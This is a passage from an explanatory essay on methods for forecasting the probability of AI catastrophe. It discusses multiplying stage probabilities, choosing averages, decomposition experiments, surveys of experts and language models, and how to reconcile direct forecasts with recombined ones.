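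An omission can distort the answer far more when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of many steps, because the product is already small. The best-known example in AI forecasting is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. They estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, giving each of ten steps a probability that assumes the earlier ones succeed.

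| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
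| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. The lowest, 16%, comes from distributions for how much computation such an AI would need and how much hardware will cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders centered the computation distribution on their estimate of the human brain's computing speed, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Cotra's forecast used about 10¹⁵. Someone who preferred her figure would give this step a much higher probability and wouldn't have to change the other nine.

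Yudkowsky had already criticized this style of argument. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky called the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He thought that people who multiply stages don't update enough on the supposition that the earlier stages succeeded, and that they overlook other routes to the outcome. He also thought they avoid assigning high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

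Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* makes a narrower criticism. A low forecast for Trump might have been reasonable in 2015. The more likely mistake was giving him only a 50% chance of passing each of the fifth and sixth stages, given that he had already passed the first four.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them very unlikely. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having watched the earlier stages succeed, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he thought Yudkowsky's two examples were too few to condemn the method. Businesses routinely multiply stages to estimate how many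 visitors to a website will buy something, and Kaufman thinks this works better than guessing the total.

Kaufman is right that multiplying is sound. However, a business can measure how many customers pass each stage, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to guess. One way to test such guesses is to merge neighbouring steps and estimate the probability of the merged step directly. The first five steps in the table multiply to 1.1%. A person who accepts all five figures but puts the probability of the merged step at 10% has contradicted herself, and should work out which answer she believes.

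Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid the fallacy. They chose general steps that don't presuppose a particular kind of AI, and they set some probabilities, including the 46% for chips and power, well above what they would have said unconditionally. Critics still found places where the conditioning seemed incomplete. For example, the 70% for avoiding war rests largely on the danger to Taiwan's chip factories, but that step is conditional on a massive expansion of chip production, after which Taiwan might matter less. Sanders replied that the estimate had perhaps relied too much on where factories are today.

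Another objection concerns routes the table leaves out. It includes five ways for progress to be derailed but none for it to be "rerailed", meaning that some extreme event puts a world that would have missed the deadline back on track. The critic who proposed the term suggested an international race to build AGI, an investment boom, and an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific discoveries. If each has a 5% chance of rerailing progress, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The first five steps give a 1% chance of being on track, and the last five a 38% chance of then avoiding derailment, so

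0.01 × 38% + 0.99 × 14% ≈ 14%.

That is more than thirty times the original answer. Even a 1% chance for each event would give about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

The 5% figures were only illustrative. The critic acknowledged that an off-track world may be off by decades, which would make it harder to put back on track than an on-track world is to derail. The objection shows that the 0.4% estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that every unlisted route has a probability close to zero, but it doesn't show that the true probability is 14%.

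Listing alternative routes to a catastrophe can make it look too likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out. Someone who names ten routes and gives each a 5% chance gets 50% by adding them up. The chance of at least one is 40% if the routes are independent, and could be as low as 5% if they all depend on the same underlying event. People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities, which inflates this total just as it deflates a product of stages. With six conditions at 50% each, disaster comes out 1.6% likely if it requires all six, and 98.4% likely if safety does.

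### Which average to use

Forecasters also disagree about how to average when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. An entrant in a 2022 essay contest tried to "dissolve" AI risk by accounting for this uncertainty. They asked 42 people from online forums for probabilities at each step of an argument like Carlsmith's, assuming AGI is invented. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the simulated risks were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty was 50% or more. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

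That figure is a *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). To average n probabilities this way, a forecaster multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean of the same simulated risks is 9.6%.

Two numbers are enough to produce the same gap. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%.

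| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1% + 20%) / 2 | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0158, converted to a probability | 1.6% |

Critics of the essay argued that betting odds require the arithmetic mean, and they are right for this example. Suppose an insurer sells policies that pay $1,000 if the harm happens. Her expected payout per policy is equally likely to be $1 or $200, so she has to charge about $100 to break even. If she charged $16, she would lose about $84 per policy on average. The law of total probability gives the same answer when the two possible risks are each given a weight of 0.5.

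The essay took its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilizations. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain ten billion civilizations or none besides ours. The average would be five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising because it had a 50% chance. Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that the number is zero, which depends more on the spread of possible numbers than on their average. A forecaster of AI risk, however, wants the probability of a single event, which is an average over the possible risks.

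The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the two numbers are different people's opinions about the same event. It did better than the arithmetic mean and the median in two large tests on past forecasts. The essay's author mildly preferred it for this reason, but cared more about showing the whole distribution. That is a good reason to publish the distribution, but not to bet at 1.6% if the simulated risks represent different worlds we might live in, which is how the essay describes them.

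Picking a different person's answer at each step also lowered the result. Suppose one person gives 10% at each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Choosing one of their answers at random for each step gives an average product of 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because few draws take all six answers from the second person. This is the covariance problem from the previous section across six steps. In the survey, multiplying each person's own answers gives an arithmetic mean of about 17%. Mixing answers from different people lowers that to 9.6%, and the choice of mean lowers it further to 1.6%.

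### An existing model built in Analytica

In 2023 researchers on the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project published a model that others can run in a web browser. They built it in Analytica, a program that displays a calculation as a diagram of linked variables. Its main inputs are probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. A user can enter her own probabilities or choose those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and can add a range of uncertainty around each one. She also scores some broader considerations, such as how past predictions of catastrophe have turned out, and sets their weight relative to the six premises.

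The user picks a deadline, such as 2070, and adjusts her probabilities to suit it, but the model's calculation never uses the date. The model therefore can't distinguish AI that arrives in 2030 from AI that arrives just before the deadline. It doesn't include compute either, but a forecaster could use compute to estimate the probability of the first premise, as Carlsmith did.

The reviewers' median result is about 9%, but their results vary widely. Another way to combine their answers is to fit a curve to the answers for each premise and multiply random draws from the six curves. Half of the resulting risks are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%.

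The researchers used the model to test the claim that uncertainty makes AI risk smaller. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, they widened the spread around all six probabilities. The median fell to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. Because the draws are independent, widening them leaves the mean of the product unchanged as long as each input's mean stays the same. They held each input's median constant instead, which caused the slight fall in the mean. Someone who becomes less sure of the six numbers therefore has no reason to think the world is safer, but does have more reason to look for new evidence, since their estimate could change a lot.

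### What to publish with the number

The forecaster should publish the whole table of weights and conditional risks along with the total, so that readers can redo the sum with different inputs. She should also give the exact wording of the harm, the threshold and the branches, and say who supplied each number and when. Someone who reads the forecast a year later can then replace an outdated compute estimate without guessing what else it affected.

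She should also state which independence assumptions she made and how much the answer changes without them. If she combined several people's views, she should say whether she multiplied each person's numbers before averaging and which mean she used. In the survey behind the 1.6%, those two choices changed the result more than tenfold. If she used a simulation, she should publish the code and the distributions, including any dependence between the draws.

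In the worked example, the forecaster would do better to report "about 2%" than 1.84%, because her inputs are too rough to justify two decimal places. She could add that the figure rises to 2.3% if faster growth makes AI more dangerous, and that in that case half the risk comes from a branch with a weight of 0.2. She could also note that she left out a 5% chance of an arms race, which could raise the original 1.84% to about 2.5%.

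## How recombined forecasts compare with direct ones

Building a forecast from branches and conditional risks takes far more work than asking someone for the probability directly. If accuracy is the aim, the extra work is worthwhile only if the result is usually closer to the truth. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Psychologists have compared the two approaches on other questions since the 1970s, and their results conflict.

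### Experiments on questions with known answers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions with known answers. One was how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The rest estimated the population, the share of people who smoked, how much each smoker used, how many cigarettes make a pound and so on, and the researchers combined the figures. They scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was. The table gives the range of median errors across the groups of students.

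| Question | Direct answer | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the United States | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
| Rolls of Polaroid color film used | 5.1–21 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 9.0–103 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 351–831 | 148–185 |

Splitting the question and recombining the answers gave a worse result than asking directly in only one of 13 comparisons, and a significantly better one in nine. It also made large errors less common. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the recombined ones.

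The gain was largest where the students knew least, which may be encouraging for AI risk, but the typical recombined answer to the hardest question was still wrong by a factor of about 150 or more. Armstrong and his co-authors also picked parts that people have fairly good general information about. In a small side test, students who had to find their own parts did worse than students who were given them, though with 11 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

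A later experiment, reported in *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), found no such gain when people gave ranges as well as best guesses. For each unknown quantity, some people estimated five points of a probability distribution directly, some used parts that the experimenters supplied, and some chose their own parts. Neither kind of splitting made the middle estimates significantly more accurate or improved *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur.

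Splitting did change the direction of the errors. Direct answers tended to be too low, and many true values lay above the level people had given only a 1% chance of being exceeded. Answers built from parts tended to be too high, and many true values lay below the level people had given a 99% chance of being exceeded. A forecaster whose recombined figure is higher than her direct one therefore can't conclude that the direct one was too low, because the recombined one may be too high.

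In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) compared direct and recombined forecasts of real events. Their 36 participants estimated the probabilities of compound events directly, and also estimated the separate and conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate them. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not.

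The closest match to averaging over branches is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), which reports two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions. For each question, the researchers picked a related event, asked for probabilities conditional on it, and combined the answers mathematically. They gave the questionnaire more than once to measure how much people's answers varied, and scored accuracy with a rule based on squared errors. The conditioned answers were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones.

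The study offers two explanations. Combining several answers cancels some of the random error in each and moves probabilities that were too close to 0 or 1 away from those extremes. Wright's result may differ partly because the probability of a compound event is a product, in which proportional errors accumulate, whereas in an average over branches they can offset one another.

### When averaging cancels error

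Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived how the random error in a recombined probability depends on the errors in its parts. A formula from Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, covers the simplest case. Let w be the weight of one of two branches, and let a and b be the probabilities of the harm in the two branches. Suppose that each of these three numbers, and also the direct answer, carries an independent random error with variance σ². The recombined forecast, wa + (1 − w)b, then has a variance of about

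[w² + (1 − w)² + (a − b)²] σ².

Because w² + (1 − w)² equals 1 − 2w(1 − w), recombining beats the direct answer whenever

(a − b)² < 2w(1 − w).

With two equally likely branches and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.59, so the variance falls by 41%. If one branch has a weight of only 0.05 and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the bracket comes to 1.16, so recombining increases the error. Conditioning on an unlikely event that would greatly change the forecast may help a forecaster think, but it is a poor way to reduce noise.

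In a forecast of AI risk the errors would not be equal. Take the opening example, with a 0.6 chance of fast growth and risks of 5% and 1%. Suppose the weight is typically off by 20 percentage points, the 5% by three points and the 1% by one point. In squared percentage points, the variance is

(0.6 × 3)² + (0.4 × 1)² + (4 × 0.2)² = 3.24 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 4.04.

The 5% accounts for 80% of the variance. A perfect forecast of compute would remove only 16% of it, reducing the typical error from 2.0 points to 1.8.

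All of this concerns random error. If the forecaster is too pessimistic about every branch, the average will be too pessimistic as well.

### From almanacs to catastrophes

Splitting a question helps most when people already know something about the smaller questions. The students who estimated tobacco production had some idea of the population of the United States. Forecasters of AI risk have no similar knowledge for estimating the chance of catastrophe at a given level of capability.

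The correction for extreme answers may not carry over to rare harms either. People are often overconfident on general knowledge questions, so moving their probabilities toward the middle tends to help. For a rare harm, moving toward the middle means raising the probability. Someone who directly forecasts a 0.1% chance of harm might, when asked about an unlikely event, give the event a 5% chance and the harm a 10% chance if it happens. The recombined forecast is then at least 0.5% (5% × 10%), which is an improvement only if 0.1% was too low.

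Researchers would also struggle to test which method is more accurate for rare harms. Suppose each harm in a class has a true probability of 1%, and one method gives 1% while the other gives 0.1%. Their squared-error scores would differ so little that it would take around 2,000 independent questions to tell the methods apart with reasonable confidence. The 1996 study needed 32 questions because its answers were not rare.

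Judging by the experiments, averaging over branches probably makes a person's answer steadier, and may also make it more accurate if she knows something about the parts. The experiments give no reason to expect a large improvement in the last step, from capability to harm.

### Coherence as a sign of skill

If nobody can score forecasts of rare harms, one might instead trust the people whose answers are consistent with each other. This approach is easy to test on language models, because researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions without giving it access to its earlier replies.

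In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked language models' forecasts for consistency with ten logical rules. One was the law of total probability, which they tested by asking a model for each probability in a separate query. One of their two measures of violations was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. For example, if a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning an American presidential election, the trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

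They then compared the violations with the models' *Brier scores* on questions that had already been settled. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. More consistent models tended to be more accurate. Across all the rules, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.85 for one measure of inconsistency on prediction-market questions, and 0.49 for the other measure on questions drawn from news articles. It was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities.

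Forcing a model to be consistent did not have the same benefit. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, answers them, and adjusts its answers until they are consistent. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but not on other rules, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. Consistency therefore appears to result from good forecasting rather than cause it, at least in those 2024 models, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

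Coherence is not a reliable sign of accuracy in people. Wright and colleagues expected more coherent participants to be more accurate but found no close relationship. The language models differed greatly in general ability, which could affect both coherence and accuracy, while the 36 people in the experiment probably differed less. An expert panel on AI risk looks more like those 36 people, so a forecaster should not choose experts by coherence alone. She can still ask an expert to reconsider an incoherent answer.

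### One survey that asked both ways

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the same people gave both kinds of forecast. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered questions. The task took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts the researchers contacted completed it.

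Respondents forecast quantities such as economic growth directly. They also gave the probability that each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) would best match AI progress by 2030, and forecast the same quantities under each one. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, while in the rapid scenario it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

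Here are the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts of yearly growth in US output over the five years to 2030:

| Scenario | Probability | Growth forecast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.77 |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 1.23 |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 0.46 |
| Recombined | 100% | | 2.5% |

The economists' median direct forecast was also 2.5%. The AI experts' forecasts for 2050 match less well. Their median probabilities for the three scenarios were 30%, 50% and 15%, and their median growth forecasts for those scenarios were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. With the probabilities scaled to add up to 100%, the recombined forecast is 3.8%, but the median direct forecast was 3.0%.

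That gap does not prove that any of the AI experts contradicted themselves. Medians need not obey the law of total probability even when every member of the group does. Suppose three people forecast a harm that can happen only if compute grows fast:

| | Chance of fast growth | Risk if growth is fast | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 10% | 5.0% |
| Chloe | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% |
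| Median | 0.5 | 10% | 2.0% |

All three forecasters are coherent, yet multiplying the medians gives 5%, while the median of their overall forecasts is 2%. Averages have the same problem because, as explained earlier, people who expect fast growth may also be the ones who consider it safe. The only fair comparison is between each person's recombined forecast and their own direct forecast.

Forecasts of quantities add another complication because respondents gave their median, not their mean. Someone who sees a 90% chance of growth near 2% and a 10% chance of growth near 10% has a median of about 2% and a mean of about 2.8%, and both correctly summarize the same forecast. A probability of harm doesn't have this problem because it is a single number.

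### How coherent the answers were

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each person's answers and invited the economists, AI experts and superforecasters to revise any that failed. The strictest check required a person's direct forecast to lie between their lowest and highest conditional forecasts, because it should be an average of them. For growth to 2030, three of the 69 economists still failed this check after the chance to revise, and the researchers left out their answers. The researchers did not contact members of the public about failed answers, and 106 of the 401 failed.

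Passing the checks is weak evidence of coherence. A direct forecast can lie inside the range and still be far from the weighted average. Another check compared the two, but according to the survey's appendix, it flagged a response only if the gap was more than five times the direct forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth directly could have given answers with a weighted average of 14% without being flagged.

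Respondents' ranges provide a harder test. For some quantities, respondents gave low, middle and high values, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a distribution to each set of values and calculated the distribution these implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. For 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question and year, no coherent distribution was possible (the appendix gives somewhat lower shares, 6% to 16%).

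An invented case shows how this happens. A respondent gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 6% growth if it comes. Overall she expects 2.8%, so she must expect 2% in the other scenarios. That difference alone gives her overall forecast a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8 × (6 − 2)²) = 1.6 percentage points.

If her overall range implies a standard deviation of one point, the two answers conflict, whatever she believes about the remaining scenarios. She described an unlikely but very different future when asked about it, but her overall range is too narrow to account for it.

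Some of these failures may come from fitting smooth curves to three numbers. Any that are real are the survey's best argument for conditional questions. A person who neglects the rapid scenario when forecasting growth may also neglect it when giving her p(doom). But the error could instead be in her answers to the conditional questions, if describing the scenario in detail led her to overrate it.

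The survey can't show whether recombined or direct forecasts are more accurate, because the 2030 outcomes are still years away. It was also a poor test of whether people's forecasts are consistent without prompting, since respondents gave all their answers in one survey and many had a chance to correct them.

### Where the economists disagreed

The researchers also used the conditional answers to split the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. Individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 78.7%, and their uncertainty about which scenario would happen accounted for 4.9%. The rest came from disagreement between economists, with 16.1% due to different views of growth within a scenario and 0.3% due to different views of how likely the scenarios were.

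By this measure, nearly all the disagreement was about what capable AI would do to the economy rather than whether it would arrive. This contradicts economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute was mainly about AI progress. If the same held for catastrophic risk, better forecasts of compute would do little to reduce disagreement among experts.

The result depends on how far the scenarios differ, though. Disagreement about their probabilities contributes roughly

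(gap in expected growth)² × (variance of people's probabilities).

With a gap of one percentage point in expected growth between branches, and probabilities that typically lie 0.1 from the average, disagreement about AI progress contributes 0.01 to a total variance of 2.2. The economists could disagree quite a lot about AI progress with little effect on their growth forecasts, because they expected similar growth either way. For a harm that is ten or twenty times as likely in one branch as in another, disagreement about AI progress could account for a very different share of the variance.

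The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios. The middle half of economists' probabilities for the slow scenario ranged from 16.8% to 60%, and the method counts any effect of these differences over how likely that scenario is as disagreement within a scenario. Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small because respondents' written reasons described broadly similar worlds.

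Some of the probabilities already look out of date. In November 2026, METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, so the software part of the slow scenario for 2030 may already be here. Although the scenario also covers robots and requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people, a reader might now prefer probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% to the economists'. If the growth forecasts stay the same, this raises the recombined figure from 2.5% to 2.75%. The change is small because the economists expected rapid progress to add little to growth.

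### Direct estimates of AI catastrophe

The studies described here include no comparable survey on extinction or a similar catastrophe, though there are plenty of direct estimates. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

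Kauk asked 241 language models the same question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that 10% is right. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. That could reflect better judgement or better recall of the same published estimates.

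*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organizations and governments carried on as usual. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance above 5% for all 24.

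| Respondents | Harm | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Language models | The same | Not stated | Median 10% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as cited by Saeri and colleagues | Extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Delphi panel, highest-rated risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

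The Delphi figures are higher than the others because their threshold for harm is much lower. Humanity would easily survive a $100 billion loss. The 21.5% figure is for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a category that overlaps with others on the list, such as cyberattacks and weapons.

This overlap makes it impossible to get an overall probability from the panel's answers. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each, the other six had 5% each, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89%. If every catastrophe on the list were the same event, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

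A recombined forecast can be compared with these direct forecasts only if both cover the same harm and the same deadline. The researchers' 5% has no deadline, so one of them could hold that estimate and also accept 2.3% for a lesser harm by 2030 without contradiction.

### The effect of wording

Small changes in a question can shift direct answers a lot. In the same 2023 survey, other researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general, even though a narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, a few different answers can move a median from 5% to 10%, but the mean also rose, to 19.4%.

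The survey's questions about capability show a larger effect. Researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The corresponding date for fully automating every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks.

The answer format also affects estimates. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the risk of extinction from AI at a few percent when they typed a percentage. When others answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples of rare events such as death by lightning, their median was below one in a million. For more ordinary events, odds seem to be the worse format. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, 29 of the 36 participants were better calibrated when giving probabilities than odds.

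Recombined forecasts also have these problems, because each conditional question has its own wording. The answer format may affect them less, though. Many people find it hard to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, and a condition such as "AI can do a year's work unaided" can raise the answer into a range they have more practice judging. No experiment seems to have tested this on AI risk, though one would be cheap to run.

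### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Some of the questions behind a risk forecast get answers within a year or two. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found nearly all of them too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

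Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

This record applies to direct estimates as much as to recombined ones. Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe by 2030 has assumed some rate of progress until then, and if they did so a year or two ago, they probably underestimated it. A recombined forecast makes that assumption explicit, so the forecaster can correct it.

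However, correcting only that part could make the forecast worse. Forecasters have expected capability gains later than they came, but in the laboratory trial described earlier they greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices. If both tendencies are general, a forecaster gives too low a probability that AI will reach the threshold and too high an estimate of the risk once it does, and the errors partly cancel in the total. If she then raises only the probability to match the news, nothing offsets her overestimate of the risk. One trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence that forecasters generally overestimate harm, but it is a reason to re-examine the harm estimate whenever the capability estimate goes up.

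Forecasters who are good at one part of a recombined forecast may not be good at the other. Superforecasters came closest in the laboratory trial but did worst on AI progress. This is a reason to get the two parts from different people.

### When the two answers disagree

Suppose the forecaster's table gives a 2.3% chance of the harm, as in the worked example where faster growth made AI more dangerous, but she says 5% when a colleague asks her directly. If both figures refer to the same harm and the same deadline, she has to revise at least one of them.

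She can find out what the 5% would require. Any of these changes to her table would bring the total to 5%:

| What would have to change | In the table | Needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk after the threshold | 5.3% | 12% |
| Chance of reaching the threshold | 38% | 95% |
| Risk if AI stays below the threshold | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Chance of reaching it, and risk afterwards | 38% and 5.3% | 60% and 8% |

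She should then ask which of these options she could defend. A 95% chance of reaching the threshold would almost rule out slow growth, but she gave slow growth a weight of 0.3 and a 14% chance of reaching the threshold. A risk of 12% is possible but higher than the 8% she gave for the fast branch alone. If she favors the 4.8%, she has probably been thinking of a danger that her table leaves out, such as terrorists using weaker systems, and that danger needs its own row. The last line requires smaller changes, and given how fast AI has been improving, 60% may be easier to defend than 38%.

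If she finds none of the changes believable, she should lower her direct answer, which may have come from a published survey or from a general sense that the subject is frightening.

Often she will revise both a little and still have a gap. Lindley and colleagues suggest treating the two answers as measurements of the same quantity, as a surveyor does when two sightings of a hilltop disagree. The best estimate is a weighted average, with each answer weighted by the inverse of its error variance. In their example, someone puts the chance of a major American energy crisis at 0.7. She also gives 0.5 if new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, and considers the two cases equally likely. Recombining gives 0.65. If all her judgements are equally uncertain except the even chance of new technology, which the example treats as exact, the recombined figure has half the variance of the direct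 one, so it gets twice the weight:

(0.7 + 2 × 0.65) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

If the errors are independent, the result is three times as precise as the direct answer. They rarely are, because the same person gives every answer with the same worries in mind. If her answers have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate stays at 0.67 but is only 1.5 times as precise as the direct answer.

For small probabilities, Lindley and colleagues suggest averaging the logarithms of the odds, because an error of one percentage point matters far more at 2% than at 50%. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, the method described in the previous section, and is suitable for combining two noisy measurements of one person's opinion.

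The forecaster might judge that her direct 5% is typically off by a factor of three and her recombined 2.3% by a factor of two. Weighting the two forecasts by these errors on a log scale gives the direct one 28% and the recombined one 72%, for a combined forecast of 2.9%. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the direct forecast falls to 11% and the combined forecast to 2.5%. The direct forecast then adds almost nothing, because it mostly repeats the recombined forecast's errors and adds more of its own.

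This calculation assumes that the forecaster has a settled opinion that the questions distort, which Lindley and colleagues call the *internal* approach. The assumption is doubtful for something as remote as human extinction, where people may make up an answer on the spot. In their *external* approach, a separate analyst treats the forecaster's answers as data and updates her own probabilities. For example, if she knows that an expert has always predicted AI progress later than it happened, she can adjust the expert's probability of reaching the threshold before recombining the estimates. This requires some record of the expert's errors, which she won't have for the harm estimate.

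The entries in the forecaster's table must combine to give whatever total she chooses. To get 2.9%, she would have to use a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, an average risk of 6.8% after it, or a smaller change to both. If she would not defend any of those figures to a colleague, she should not publish that total.
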